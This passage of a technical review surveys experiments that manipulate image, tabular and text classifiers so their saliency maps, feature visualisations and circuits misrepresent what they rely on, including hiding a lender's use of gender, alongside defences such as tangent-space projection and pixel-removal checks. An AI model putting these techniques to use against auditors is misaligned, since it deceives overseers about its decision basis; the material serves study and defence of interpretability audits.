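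They chose a picture of the number 42 as the target. They used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and a larger network, VGG16, for CIFAR-10. On test images not used in fine-tuning, the maps resembled the 42 with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single altered network showed the 42 under the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although the theorem does not cover integrated gradients. They also produced the 42 with LRP.

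They summarise the cost as a change of about 0.2 points in accuracy and a mean squared error of order 0.001 in the output probabilities. Their detailed results, with ranges over the four explainers, show that this is too favourable for CIFAR-10:

| Data set | Original accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Mean squared error of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
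| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

These measures do not give the fidelity directly. If the prediction for an image switches from full probability on one class to full probability on another, its squared error averaged over ten classes is 0.2. An average error of 0.008 could therefore mean that 4 percent of the CIFAR-10 images changed class completely, or that many more changed slightly. The theorem guarantees exact agreement on real data, but the CIFAR-10 networks agree only approximately.

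The maps are clearly false, because the altered networks still classify digits, clothes and animals about as well as before, which they could not do by relying on the same 42-shaped group of pixels in every image. But a 42 on every map would reveal the manipulation, so a real provider would need a target that an auditor might believe. The experiment shows how much control a provider has over the maps, but not how convincing a forgery can be.

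### Projecting gradients onto the tangent directions

Fine-tuning could have moved the maps in two ways. It could have changed the off-manifold slopes, as the theorem describes, or it could have used the small changes in predictions to alter slopes along the data, like the ripples described earlier. Anders and colleagues could tell these apart because two models that agree on all real data must also have the same slopes along the data:

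$$P\,\nabla\tilde f(x)=P\,\nabla f(x)$$

If the manipulation happened off the manifold, projecting both gradients onto the tangent directions should bring the two models' maps back together.

In the credit example, projection completely removes the manipulation. Anders and colleagues treat the applicants as filling a flat plane with two tangent directions, a change in gender and a joint change in income and taxes. Projection turns both (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 400.1, −1000) into (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender again makes up most of the total, about 88 percent.

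Nobody knows the tangent directions for images in advance, so Anders and colleagues estimated them. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a 30-dimensional plane through them. This failed on CIFAR-10, where even an image's nearest neighbours were not small variations of it. For that dataset they trained a separate autoencoder for each class, which took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They estimated the tangent directions from how the reconstruction changes as the code changes.

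After projection, the original and altered networks had visually and numerically similar maps on all three data sets, and the 42 largely disappeared. This supports the theory that the fine-tuning had mostly changed off-manifold slopes.

The projected maps also looked less noisy, but this is weak evidence that they are right. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found that even random scores look structured once they lie in the tangent directions. They showed people the tangent and off-manifold parts of attributions for digits and asked which was more structured. Participants picked the tangent part 580 times out of 600 and never picked the off-manifold part. Since projection gives any map some of the structure of the data, it may also make two maps more alike even if their models have little in common. Comparing the projected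 maps of two unrelated networks would show how large this effect is.

A provider who knows that the auditor will project can train against the projected maps directly. Anders and colleagues tried this, first with the same weight on the explanation loss as before and then with more than twice that weight. The projected maps remained much harder to move towards the 42, as the theory predicts, because changing a slope along the data also changes the model's predictions for neighbouring real inputs. Noppel considers projection effective in principle against model manipulation, because the projection depends only on the data set.

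Projection does not protect against logit shifts, however, because a function added to every logit can vary along the data as well as across it, and projection keeps the part that varies along the data. To guard against both logit shifts and changes to the gradient across the data, an auditor has to project the gradient of a probability or of a logit difference. Integrated gradients is also a problem because most points between the baseline and the input are not real data, and two models that agree on all real inputs can have different slopes at those points in every direction. Anders and colleagues apply the input's projection at every point on the path. This worked better in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover it.

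### Off-manifold gradients in networks nobody has manipulated

Anders and colleagues argue that ordinary training leaves the off-manifold part of a gradient essentially random. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for a simple case. They assumed that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace and that only the first of two layers is trained. Every update to a neuron's weights is then a combination of training inputs, and none of these has any off-manifold component. So the off-manifold part of the weights keeps its random starting values for as long as training lasts. With high probability, the off-manifold part of the gradient has a length of at least

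$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{D-d}{D}}$$

where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active for the input. If half of them are active and $d$ is much smaller than $D$, this is about 0.5. Smaller starting weights reduce the off-manifold gradient, as does a penalty on large weights, which shrinks even those weights that the data never touch. Anders and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with such a penalty and could still manipulate it. A provider who adds an explanation loss supplies the training signal that the data lack.

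Bordt and colleagues measured how much of a trained network's gradient lies off the manifold. They generated 1,024-pixel images of digits from a model with 10 underlying variables, so that they knew the tangent directions exactly, and trained a convolutional network on them. On average, the part of the gradient in the tangent directions had 0.31 of the gradient's full length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. About 90 percent of the gradient's squared length therefore still lay off the manifold. The gradients' alignment with the manifold began at the random level, rose quickly early in training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. They also proved that high accuracy does not ensure alignment, by constructing a problem in which a classifier that makes no errors has purely off-manifold gradients for almost half of the inputs.

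Enlarging the same images to 256 by 256 pixels reduced the share of the gradient in the tangent directions. Enlarging multiplies the number of pixels by 64 without adding information, just as the tax column added a feature but no new information for the bank. A provider who chooses the input format can therefore create off-manifold directions.

Training a network to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs raised the share from 0.31 to 0.68. In a related result, Srinivas and colleagues proved that a model's gradients lie along the data exactly when its output is insensitive to small off-manifold changes. A provider that must show its model is insensitive in this way can't also give it large off-manifold slopes. The altered credit model would fail such a test, because changing only the taxes, by 0.001, changes its logit by 1.

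### Tables with few redundant features

The bound of $d/D$ is much weaker for tables than for images. In the credit example, the data fill a two-dimensional plane in a three-dimensional space, so the bound is 0.67. Anders and colleagues scale the scores so that no squared error can exceed 1, so this bound rules out very little. Without the tax column there would be no off-manifold direction, and a logistic regression on gender and income would have only one possible gradient. A lender with a dozen unrelated numerical features can do similarly little to manipulate the gradient.

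But real applicants do not fill that plane, because in the data gender takes only two values. If the lender is free to use a more complicated model, this gives it an easier way to cheat than the tax column does. It can replace the term $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}$ in the logit by

$$0.9\cdot\frac{3\,x_{\text{gender}}-x_{\text{gender}}^3}{2}$$

This equals 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, as before, so every decision stays the same. Its slope is $1.35\,(1-x_{\text{gender}}^2)$, which is zero at both values. The gradient on gender and income is now (0, 0.1). Gender's score has dropped from 0.9 to 0, so gender appears irrelevant and all of the attribution goes to income. No weight is suspiciously large. When a feature has only a few possible values, the slope at a real record depends on what the model does between those values, where there are no data.

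Projection would not help here, because an auditor who counts only continuous changes as tangent directions would remove gender's score from the honest model as well. An explainer that compares the two real values of gender would work better. Integrated gradients gives a woman a gender score of −1.8 when the baseline is an otherwise identical man. KernelSHAP would not be misled either, because its background records include both genders.

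### Uncertainty about the manifold

Pope and colleagues note that the manifold assumption is controversial for natural images, though they find support for it. Even where it holds, estimates of $d$ vary. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites values from 5 to 13 for MNIST. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to images of the digit 1. Seven gave between 8 and 15 dimensions, and one gave 85. For FashionMNIST, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated about 40 dimensions even after shrinking the images to 144 pixels. That is 28 percent of the number of inputs, much higher than the tiny ratio the theorem assumes.

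A provider can manipulate a network without knowing the manifold, since the two-term loss requires only training images. The auditor does have to estimate the manifold, and her check suffers if she assumes too many dimensions or too few. Anders and colleagues chose 30 dimensions because planes of that size reconstructed the images well. This exceeds most estimates for MNIST, and a provider can still alter the projected map along each extra dimension. For FashionMNIST, 30 may be too few, in which case the projection would discard part of what the model responds to.

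*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) warns that simple linear methods can mistake off-manifold directions for tangent ones when the data lie on a curved surface. Anders and colleagues describe estimating the tangent directions as challenging and computationally demanding for datasets as large as ImageNet. Yet these datasets have the smallest $d/D$, so they leave a provider the most room to manipulate gradients.

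## Experiments that fine-tune image classifiers to show false saliency maps

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three well-known ImageNet classifiers, all networks of practical size, so that their saliency maps highlighted the wrong parts of the image. Most of the manipulated networks lost one to three percentage points of accuracy. Anders and colleagues explained this result a year later.

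### Training on the explanation as well as the labels

Let $w_0$ be the weights of the original network and $w$ the weights during fine-tuning. Heo and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal L(w)=\mathcal L_C(w)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_F(w,w_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy on the correct labels), and the second is an explanation loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them and ranged from 0.25 to 15 in the experiments.

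Training requires the gradient of the explanation loss with respect to every weight, so the attribution itself has to be differentiated. Computing a Grad-CAM map already involves a backward step from the logit to a late layer. Heo and colleagues treat the whole computation, including this backward step, as one forward calculation that ends in the explanation loss, and differentiate it with respect to the weights. The same method works for LRP because each of its steps is a formula in activations and weights.

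For example, if a network's logit is $w_2w_1x$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w_1w_2$. A small increase in $w_1$ changes that gradient by $w_2$ times as much, so training can adjust $w_1$ in the direction that makes the attribution larger or smaller.

### Four kinds of false map

Heo and colleagues tried four explanation losses. Below, $\phi_w$ is the map that the fine-tuned network produces for an image, and $D$ is the number of positions in the map.

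Location fooling pulls every map towards a fixed mask $m$, which is 1 on a frame around the edge of the image and 0 in the middle:

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert\phi_w-m\rVert^2$$

Each side of the frame is one seventh as wide as the image. Heo and colleagues count an image as fooled if this loss is at most 0.2, a threshold they chose by looking at maps from different stages of training. The threshold is fairly lenient, since a map with a score of 1 on the whole frame and 0.6 everywhere else would pass with a loss of about 0.18.

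Top-$k$ fooling suppresses the scores of the pixels that ranked in the top $k$ percent of the original network's saliency map. Its loss is the sum of those pixels' absolute scores, and an image counts as fooled if that sum is at most 0.3.

Centre-of-mass fooling pushes the average position of the scores, weighted by their size, as far as possible from where it was:

$$-\lVert C(\phi_w)-C(\phi_{w_0})\rVert_1,\qquad C(\phi)=\frac{\sum_j j\,\phi_j}{\sum_j \phi_j}$$

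Here $j$ is a position in the map. Success requires a move of at least a tenth of the image's diagonal.

Heo and colleagues call these three passive fooling, because they only make the maps uninformative. In active fooling, the map for one class takes the place of the map for another. For classes $a$ and $b$ the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2D}\Big(\lVert\phi^a_w-\phi^b_{w_0}\rVert^2+\lVert\phi^b_w-\phi^a_{w_0}\rVert^2\Big)$$

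Heo and colleagues made 1,300 composite images of African elephants and fire engines, each a two-by-two grid with two pictures of each class in varying positions, and kept 200 for testing. They counted a map as swapped if its rank correlation with the other class's original map exceeded its correlation with the original map for its own class by at least 0.5.

### Results on ImageNet

The experiments used the pretrained convolutional networks VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The table gives the percentage of images on which the manipulation succeeded when the training loss and the test used the same explainer. Heo and colleagues tested the three passive methods on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and the swap on the 200 composites. They drew the LRP maps at a late layer and found these easier to manipulate than pixel-level maps.

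| Target | Explainer | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-$k$ | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Top-$k$ | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Swap, elephant map | Grad-CAM | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Swap, fire engine map | Grad-CAM | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
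| Swap, elephant map | LRP | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Swap, fire engine map | LRP | 95.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 |

Heo and colleagues report that the fine-tuning usually lowered Top-1 accuracy by about two points and Top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five most likely, by about one point. Location fooling of Grad-CAM lowered Top-1 accuracy from 72.4 to 71.5 percent on VGG19, from 76.1 to 74.2 percent on ResNet50 and from 74.4 to 73.7 percent on DenseNet121. The largest fall in Top-1 accuracy was 3.1 points, for location fooling of LRP on ResNet50, and the smallest was 0.2 points, for the Grad-CAM swap on the same network.

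These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the original network. Fidelity is probably high, since fine-tuning started from the original weights and used very small learning rates. But the classification loss rewards correct labels, so it does nothing to preserve the original's mistakes, which an auditor may care about most.

Accuracy on the two classes whose maps were swapped matters more than overall accuracy, because the maps for those classes are the false ones. Heo and colleagues report that the accuracy losses were spread over all classes, but their check is coarse, with 50 validation images per class, and one result suggests otherwise. After the LRP swap on VGG19, which was one of the most successful swaps, accuracy on fire engines fell from 94 to 78 percent, meaning eight fewer images were classified correctly.

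The swap almost never worked on DenseNet121. The fooling loss had a larger weight there ($\lambda$ was 15, compared with 2 on the other networks), and Top-1 accuracy still fell by at least 2.5 points, so too small a weight does not explain the failure. Heo and colleagues suspect that the failure is related to the model's complexity. They add that their threshold may be too strict, since some maps did visibly spread towards the wrong object.

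Training a model to fool one explainer fooled others to varying degrees. The LRP swap on VGG19 also swapped about 96 percent of the Grad-CAM maps, but location fooling of LRP on the same network fooled Grad-CAM on only 0.8 percent of images. Location fooling of Grad-CAM fooled LRP on at most 5.8 percent of images in any of the three networks. In DenseNet121, training against LRP fooled LRP on 26.6 percent of images and the plain gradient on 88.2 percent.

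An auditor who runs a second explainer would therefore often get a different map, but this is only weak evidence of manipulation, because explainers also disagree about models that haven't been manipulated. A provider can also train against several explainers at once, or train against one and hope the false map transfers to others. Anders and colleagues got one network to show the 42 under three explainers.

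### Removing pixels to see what the model relies on

A changed saliency map is false only if the model still relies on the same parts of the image. This is a concern for Grad-CAM, which scores positions in a late layer that each respond to a large part of the image. Fine-tuning might therefore teach a network to carry information about a central object in positions at the edge of that layer. The map would then correctly show which positions the network uses but misrepresent which parts of the image it relies on.

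Heo and colleagues tested for such changes by removing pixels from 10,000 images step by step and recording how far the prediction fell. They did this for the original DenseNet121 and for the version they had manipulated with top-$k$ fooling of Grad-CAM. They removed pixels in three orders: highest scores first on the original map, highest scores first on the manipulated map, and at random. The better a map reflects what the network uses, the faster the prediction should fall when its highest-scoring pixels are removed first.

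With the original map's order, the two networks' curves were almost identical. With the manipulated map's order, both networks' predictions fell more slowly than with random removal. So the manipulated network still depended on the regions that the original map marked, and its own map marked regions that mattered less than random ones.

This is good evidence that the map is false, because it comes from the model's behaviour and not from the explainer. However, it covers only one of the 24 combinations of network, explainer and target. The curves are also averages over 10,000 images, so the network could have changed what it uses in some images without a visible effect on the curves. For location fooling, the conclusion is plausible even without the test, since a network could hardly tell a thousand classes apart with 74 percent accuracy from the edges of photographs. The swap most needs a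 test, because a network that had learned to confuse the two classes might produce swapped maps that are accurate.

### Noise in the weights, robust training and SmoothGrad

Small random changes to an input can reveal that an attacker has tampered with it, because the attack often depends on exact pixel values. Heo and colleagues tested whether noise could also expose a manipulated model. They added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of the original ResNet50 and of the one they had location-fooled with LRP. Accuracy fell in much the same way in both networks, and the share of fooled images did not change radically. An auditor could therefore not use this noise to detect the manipulation or restore the original maps.

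Heo and colleagues conclude that detecting or undoing the manipulation would not be simple. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that random noise fails on this one network, which suggests that the false maps do not depend on finely tuned weights. A method that uses knowledge of the data, such as projection onto the tangent directions, can succeed where random noise fails.

Training for robustness did not prevent the manipulation either. Heo and colleagues first trained a ResNet50 to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs, then added location fooling of Grad-CAM while the robust training continued. Accuracy on ordinary and attacked images held steady, and the highlighting in the example maps moved to the frame. This result does not contradict the proof by Srinivas and colleagues that a model insensitive to off-manifold changes has gradients along the data, because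 the proof concerns gradients with respect to pixels. Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to a late layer, which robust training at the input does not directly control.

SmoothGrad was much harder to fool. When Heo and colleagues location-fooled VGG19 using the plain gradient, its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false only after the network had lost around 10 points of Top-5 accuracy, roughly ten times the usual loss. This fits the earlier calculation that averaging over nearby points limits the effect of a steep local slope. The result may overstate the protection, however, because the training loss contained the plain gradient and not SmoothGrad. A provider who trained against SmoothGrad directly might lose less accuracy. Integrated gradients also averages over many points, and Anders and colleagues fooled it on small images with a modest loss of accuracy.

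### How much of the manipulation is a logit shift

Heo and colleagues used cross-entropy, which, unlike the loss that Anders and colleagues used, does not penalise adding the same amount to every logit. Their networks could therefore have lowered the explanation loss in this way. If they did, an auditor could undo much of the manipulation by explaining differences between logits.

An experiment in *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) lets us estimate how much this matters. They fine-tuned four ImageNet classifiers for one epoch towards a frame-shaped target like that of Heo and colleagues. They then compared the maps for 5,000 images before and after fine-tuning, using both Grad-CAM and a variant that explains the logit minus the mean of all the other logits. The table shows how much each kind of map changed, measured as the mean squared difference between maps scaled from 0 to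 1.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Variant with the mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 |

On the unmodified networks, the two methods gave nearly the same maps, with a difference below 0.001, so the mean of the logits contributes almost nothing to those maps. After manipulation, subtracting the mean removed between 55 and 84 percent of the change in the first three networks. This suggests that much of the change came through the mean, which does not affect the predicted probabilities. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most recent design of the four, subtraction did not reduce the change, so the manipulation must have altered its maps in another way.

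Subtracting the strongest rival's logit instead of the mean would also cancel a pure shift. But that variant moved by 0.120 on DenseNet-121, more than Grad-CAM did, so a shift is only part of the change. The variant may have moved because fine-tuning changes which class is the strongest rival.

Piland and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones. Networks trained to show saliency on the frame reached an accuracy score of 0.977, against 0.972 for networks trained to show it on regions that human experts had marked. Piland and colleagues did not use pixel-removal tests, arguing that these measure sensitivity to altered pixels while the attack concerns altered activations. This reasoning is questionable, because a map is false if it misrepresents which pixels the network is sensitive to. Similar accuracy in two separately trained groups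 of networks doesn't show that both use the same parts of the eye.

### Building a false map into the network

Fine-tuning only approximates the target saliency map. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) got almost exact control over Grad-CAM by modifying the network by hand. They added one feature map to the 512 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer.

The extra map dominates the Grad-CAM heatmap if its activations are very large and the logit is very sensitive to them. In the simplest version, the extra map has the value 100 everywhere for every image, and it feeds into the next fully connected layer with weights of 100. This adds a large constant to that layer, which a lower bias cancels exactly. The logit would still change sharply if the extra map changed, so Grad-CAM gives a flat heatmap for every image.

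Viering and colleagues made the saliency map show a picture of their choice, a smiley face, by replacing the constant with a large multiple of that picture and adjusting the bias again. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set was 71.59 percent before and after both changes, with tiny differences from rounding.

These two networks compute the same outputs as the original for every image, so they must rely on the input in the same way. This makes them clearer examples of deception than any fine-tuned network, but it also means they can deceive only explanation methods that use the network's internals. The gradient with respect to the pixels is unchanged, as are the explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP. Viering and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM violates implementation invariance, because it gives different explanations for networks that compute the same function.

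A heatmap that never changes would make an auditor suspicious. In another version, a small network with random weights draws a different pattern for each image, which looks more plausible. A constant bias can't cancel a varying pattern, so Viering and colleagues cut the connection to the next layer and added a function of the extra map directly to every logit. With $s$ as the sum of the extra map's activations, the function is

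$$G(s)=0.01\cdot\big(10{,}000\,s \bmod 1\big)$$

$G$ is a sawtooth version of the ripple described earlier. It repeatedly rises with a slope of 100 and drops back to zero, never exceeding 0.01. Because it adds the same amount to every logit, it is also a logit shift, so explaining a difference between logits would expose it. This would not generally work against the smiley, whose signal passes through several layers and reaches the classes with different strengths. Another version shows a false map only when the image contains a particular sticker.

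Viering and colleagues acknowledged that anyone who inspects the code or a diagram of the network could discover the added parts. They expected similar attacks to be possible without architectural changes, because trained networks have many redundant weights. The fine-tuning by Heo and colleagues supports this, though it reduced accuracy somewhat and produced less exact maps.

### Feature visualisations and circuits

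The same kind of fine-tuning can falsify explanations of a network's parts, such as feature visualisations. These are pictures meant to show what a single neuron or channel responds to. They can be synthetic, made by an optimiser that starts from noise and changes the pixels to maximise the activation, or they can be the real images that activate the neuron most. Feature visualisations describe a part of the model rather than a single prediction, so they are not attributions. But auditors can combine the two, using attributions to find which internal features drove a prediction and visualisations to interpret those features.

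Synthetic visualisations depend on how the neuron responds to images that no camera would take, which gives a provider the same freedom as off-manifold gradients. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, use it to build a slope that leads from the noise to a picture of their choice. Let $q$ be the current image and $q_t$ the target. In the region between the starting noise and the target, they train the neuron's activation towards

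$$C-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q_t-q\rVert^2$$

whose gradient is $\gamma(q_t-q)$ and so always points at the target. Each step of size $\eta$ then covers a fraction $\eta\gamma$ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is one tenth, about half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second loss term keeps activations on real images close to their original values.

On ResNet-50, they made the visualisation of the output neuron for wolf spiders resemble a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 percent, and the neuron still separated wolf spiders from other images essentially perfectly. The visualisation had the dog's eyes and fur pattern but not the layout of the target picture. Giving the manipulation more weight did not bring the visualisation much closer to the target and soon made the classifier far less accurate, with accuracy falling to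 22 percent at one setting.

Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among 16 versions of VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 points of accuracy, while the widest lost 2 to 5 and came closest to the target. Network size may help explain why Heo and colleagues' swap failed on DenseNet121, which has the fewest weights of their three networks, but the two attacks and the architectures also differ.

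The nine real test images that most activated the wolf spider neuron were of much the same kind before and after the manipulation, although a Dalmatian took first place. An auditor who looks at real images as well as synthetic ones could therefore notice that the two don't match.

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) tried to defeat that check by changing both kinds of visualisation at once. Their fine-tuning works on all channels of a layer together, raising the lowest activations in a small neighbourhood around chosen target images. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, both kinds of visualisation changed for most channels, and the model's accuracy fell from 56.5 to 56.0 percent. The synthetic pictures became nearly identical across channels, which would alert an auditor.

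Some of these changes may not be deceptive, because a new visualisation may be accurate if the channel now responds to different things. In the fifth layer, the channels' rankings of images stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.75. In the fourth layer the correlation was −0.28, which Nanfack and colleagues interpret as a likely change in what the channels do. Bareeva and colleagues also object that the new visualisations may be accurate. When they ran the method on their own wolf spider task, accuracy fell by at least 7 points and the visualisation looked hardly any more like the Dalmatian.

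Nanfack and colleagues then looked at circuits, small subnetworks that reproduce the behaviour of one channel. To find a circuit, one gives every convolutional kernel a score, the average over its weights of

$$\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\right|$$

where $f$ is the channel's activation, and keeps the kernels with the highest scores. The formula is gradient times input with weights in place of inputs. Circuits resisted the first attack to a surprising degree. At least half of the displayed channels in each earlier layer stayed in the circuit they examined. When they kept only 30 percent of its parameters, the channel's original visualisation came back, because pruning had removed what the fine-tuning had added.

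The attack adds a loss term that pushes the highest-ranked kernels down the ranking. In tests on 30 AlexNet channels, ten from each of three layers, the new kernel ranking correlated only weakly with the old one in the layers before the channel, while AlexNet's accuracy held up. The channel's visualisation stayed roughly the same, but the circuit now consisted of different kernels. The attack worked less well on several circuits at once unless accuracy was allowed to fall, which limits a provider who wants to hide more than one channel.

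### Vision transformers

All the saliency-map experiments above used convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them through attention, have since become a standard alternative. As of late 2026, no one appears to have replicated the work of Heo and colleagues on a vision transformer. The closest modern repeat, by Piland and colleagues, used four convolutional networks.

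Repeating the Grad-CAM experiments unchanged on transformers would make little sense, because Grad-CAM can fail on transformers that nobody has manipulated. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a small vision transformer and deleted image regions in the order of their scores. The deletion score, which is lower for better maps, was 0.492, no better than the 0.480 for random deletion. Attention rollout, an explainer that follows attention through the layers, scored 0.221 on the same model. A replication on transformers would have to target explainers like attention rollout.

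A vision transformer's attention seems easy to change. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tuned one so that its attention resembled human attention, and found strong statistical evidence that its accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. The experiment does not establish whether the model now uses the image differently or only attends to it differently. Its purpose was honest, but a provider could try the same procedure with a misleading target.

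The closest work to an attack on a transformer is by Bareeva and colleagues, who falsified feature visualisations in two transformers. In ViT-L/32, the falsified visualisation matched the target image's general composition but not its details. For the other, they built a weapon detector on CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match images with text, and taught it to classify assault rifles as harmless. They then changed the visualisation of the model's internal feature for assault rifles to show a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as a non-weapon and recognised 98.0 percent of other weapons, down from 99.3 percent. An auditor who traced a wrong decision to this feature and relied on its synthetic image would conclude that the model had detected a penguin.

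## Experiments that hide a sensitive feature in tabular and text models

To hide its use of gender, a lender has to make one named feature look unimportant. There is less room to change gradients off the data manifold in a table with a dozen or so features than in a photograph. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) nevertheless retrained networks in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* so that a sensitive feature fell almost to the bottom of the importance ranking under six explainers. Their evidence that the networks still used the feature is weaker than their evidence that its ranking fell.

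### Penalising the gradient of one feature

Dimanov and colleagues take a trained network and continue training it with an explanation loss on the sensitive feature $j$:

$$\mathcal L'=\mathcal L+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x^{(i)}_j}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy, $n$ is the number of training records and $\alpha$ is 3. The added term is small when a slight change in feature $j$ would hardly affect the loss on any training record.

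A logit shift can't reduce this term, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. With two classes, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_j}=-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial(f_a-f_b)}{\partial x_j}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class $a$. A network could also shrink the derivative by becoming more confident, but the factor $1-p$ is the same for every feature, so this would not change their ranking.

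The experiments covered four data sets: Adult (census records), German Credit, COMPAS and Bank (a bank's marketing records). The sensitive features were age, gender, race and marital status, though not all in every data set, for a total of ten across the four. The networks had from zero to nine hidden layers, with ten random initialisations for each depth.

The six explainers were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, guided backpropagation and expected gradients. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. Expected gradients, which Dimanov and colleagues label SHAP, approximates Shapley values by averaging integrated gradients over baselines taken from other people's records.

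The table shows the results for gender on the Adult training records, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Ranks run from 0 for the highest-scoring feature to 13 for the lowest.

| Explainer | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | Records with gender in the top five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3 |
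| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 29 |
| Expected gradients | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |

Gender also fell in the ranking on test records. But it was only moderately important to begin with, and no explainer had ranked it first for more than about 106 training records on average.

The weight $\alpha$ worked best between 0.1 and 10. Very large values produced a network that gave everyone the same prediction, regardless of their features.

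### Changed predictions

Dimanov and colleagues describe the change in accuracy as small. They also report how many test predictions changed, which measures fidelity directly. The ranges below cover the sensitive features in each data set.

| Data set | Fall in test accuracy (points) | Changed test predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.7–3.1 | 10.3–10.7% |
| Bank | 2.2–2.3 | 7.4–7.5% |
| COMPAS | 2.7–3.2 | 18.4–19.0% |
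| German Credit | 4.2–5.8 | 15.9–17.7% |

Fidelity was therefore between 81 and 93 percent. For gender on Adult, accuracy fell by 2.7 points while 10.3 percent of predictions changed. Because there are only two classes, about 6.5 percent of predictions went from right to wrong and 3.8 percent from wrong to right.

Changes on this scale make the result hard to interpret. Suppose switching gender would have changed the original network's prediction for 5 percent of people. Retraining that changes 10 percent of all predictions could have eliminated all of those cases.

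### Unfair outcomes with an attribution of zero

Dimanov and colleagues argue that a model can be arbitrarily unfair to a group while its attribution to the sensitive feature is zero. In their example, a network bases its decisions on one continuous feature and ignores whether a person is young or mature. It wrongly refuses the only young person. It decides correctly for all four mature people, approving two and refusing two.

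| Measure | What it compares | Young | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of deserving people approved | 0% | 100% |
| Equal accuracy | Share of people classified correctly | 0% | 100% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all people approved | 0% | 50% |

Adding more approved mature people raises the last figure towards 100 percent. The groups are tiny, but copying each person a thousand times would give the same percentages.

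As with the proxy for gender discussed earlier, the zero attribution is correct, so the example involves no deception. The unfairness comes from the other feature. An auditor who wants to know about outcomes has to measure them, even if the provider is honest.

Dimanov and colleagues measured outcomes in the retrained networks with these three measures and three others. They found no consistent pattern, as some networks became less fair, some became fairer and some hardly changed. The two published versions summarise one comparison in opposite ways. The conference version describes the original network as more unfair on equal opportunity and demographic parity, while the workshop version describes the modified network as more often the unfair one. The workshop version adds that retraining consistently made networks with up to five hidden layers less fair but had mixed effects on deeper ones.

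### Hiding a feature or no longer using it

The main objection to the experiment, as to any explanation loss, is that the network may have stopped using the feature. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) uses almost the same penalty as Dimanov and colleagues to make a network stop using features that a person has marked as irrelevant. It penalizes the gradient of the log probability with respect to those features. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2020) uses penalties built from SHAP values to make models fairer, and Adult is one of its data sets.

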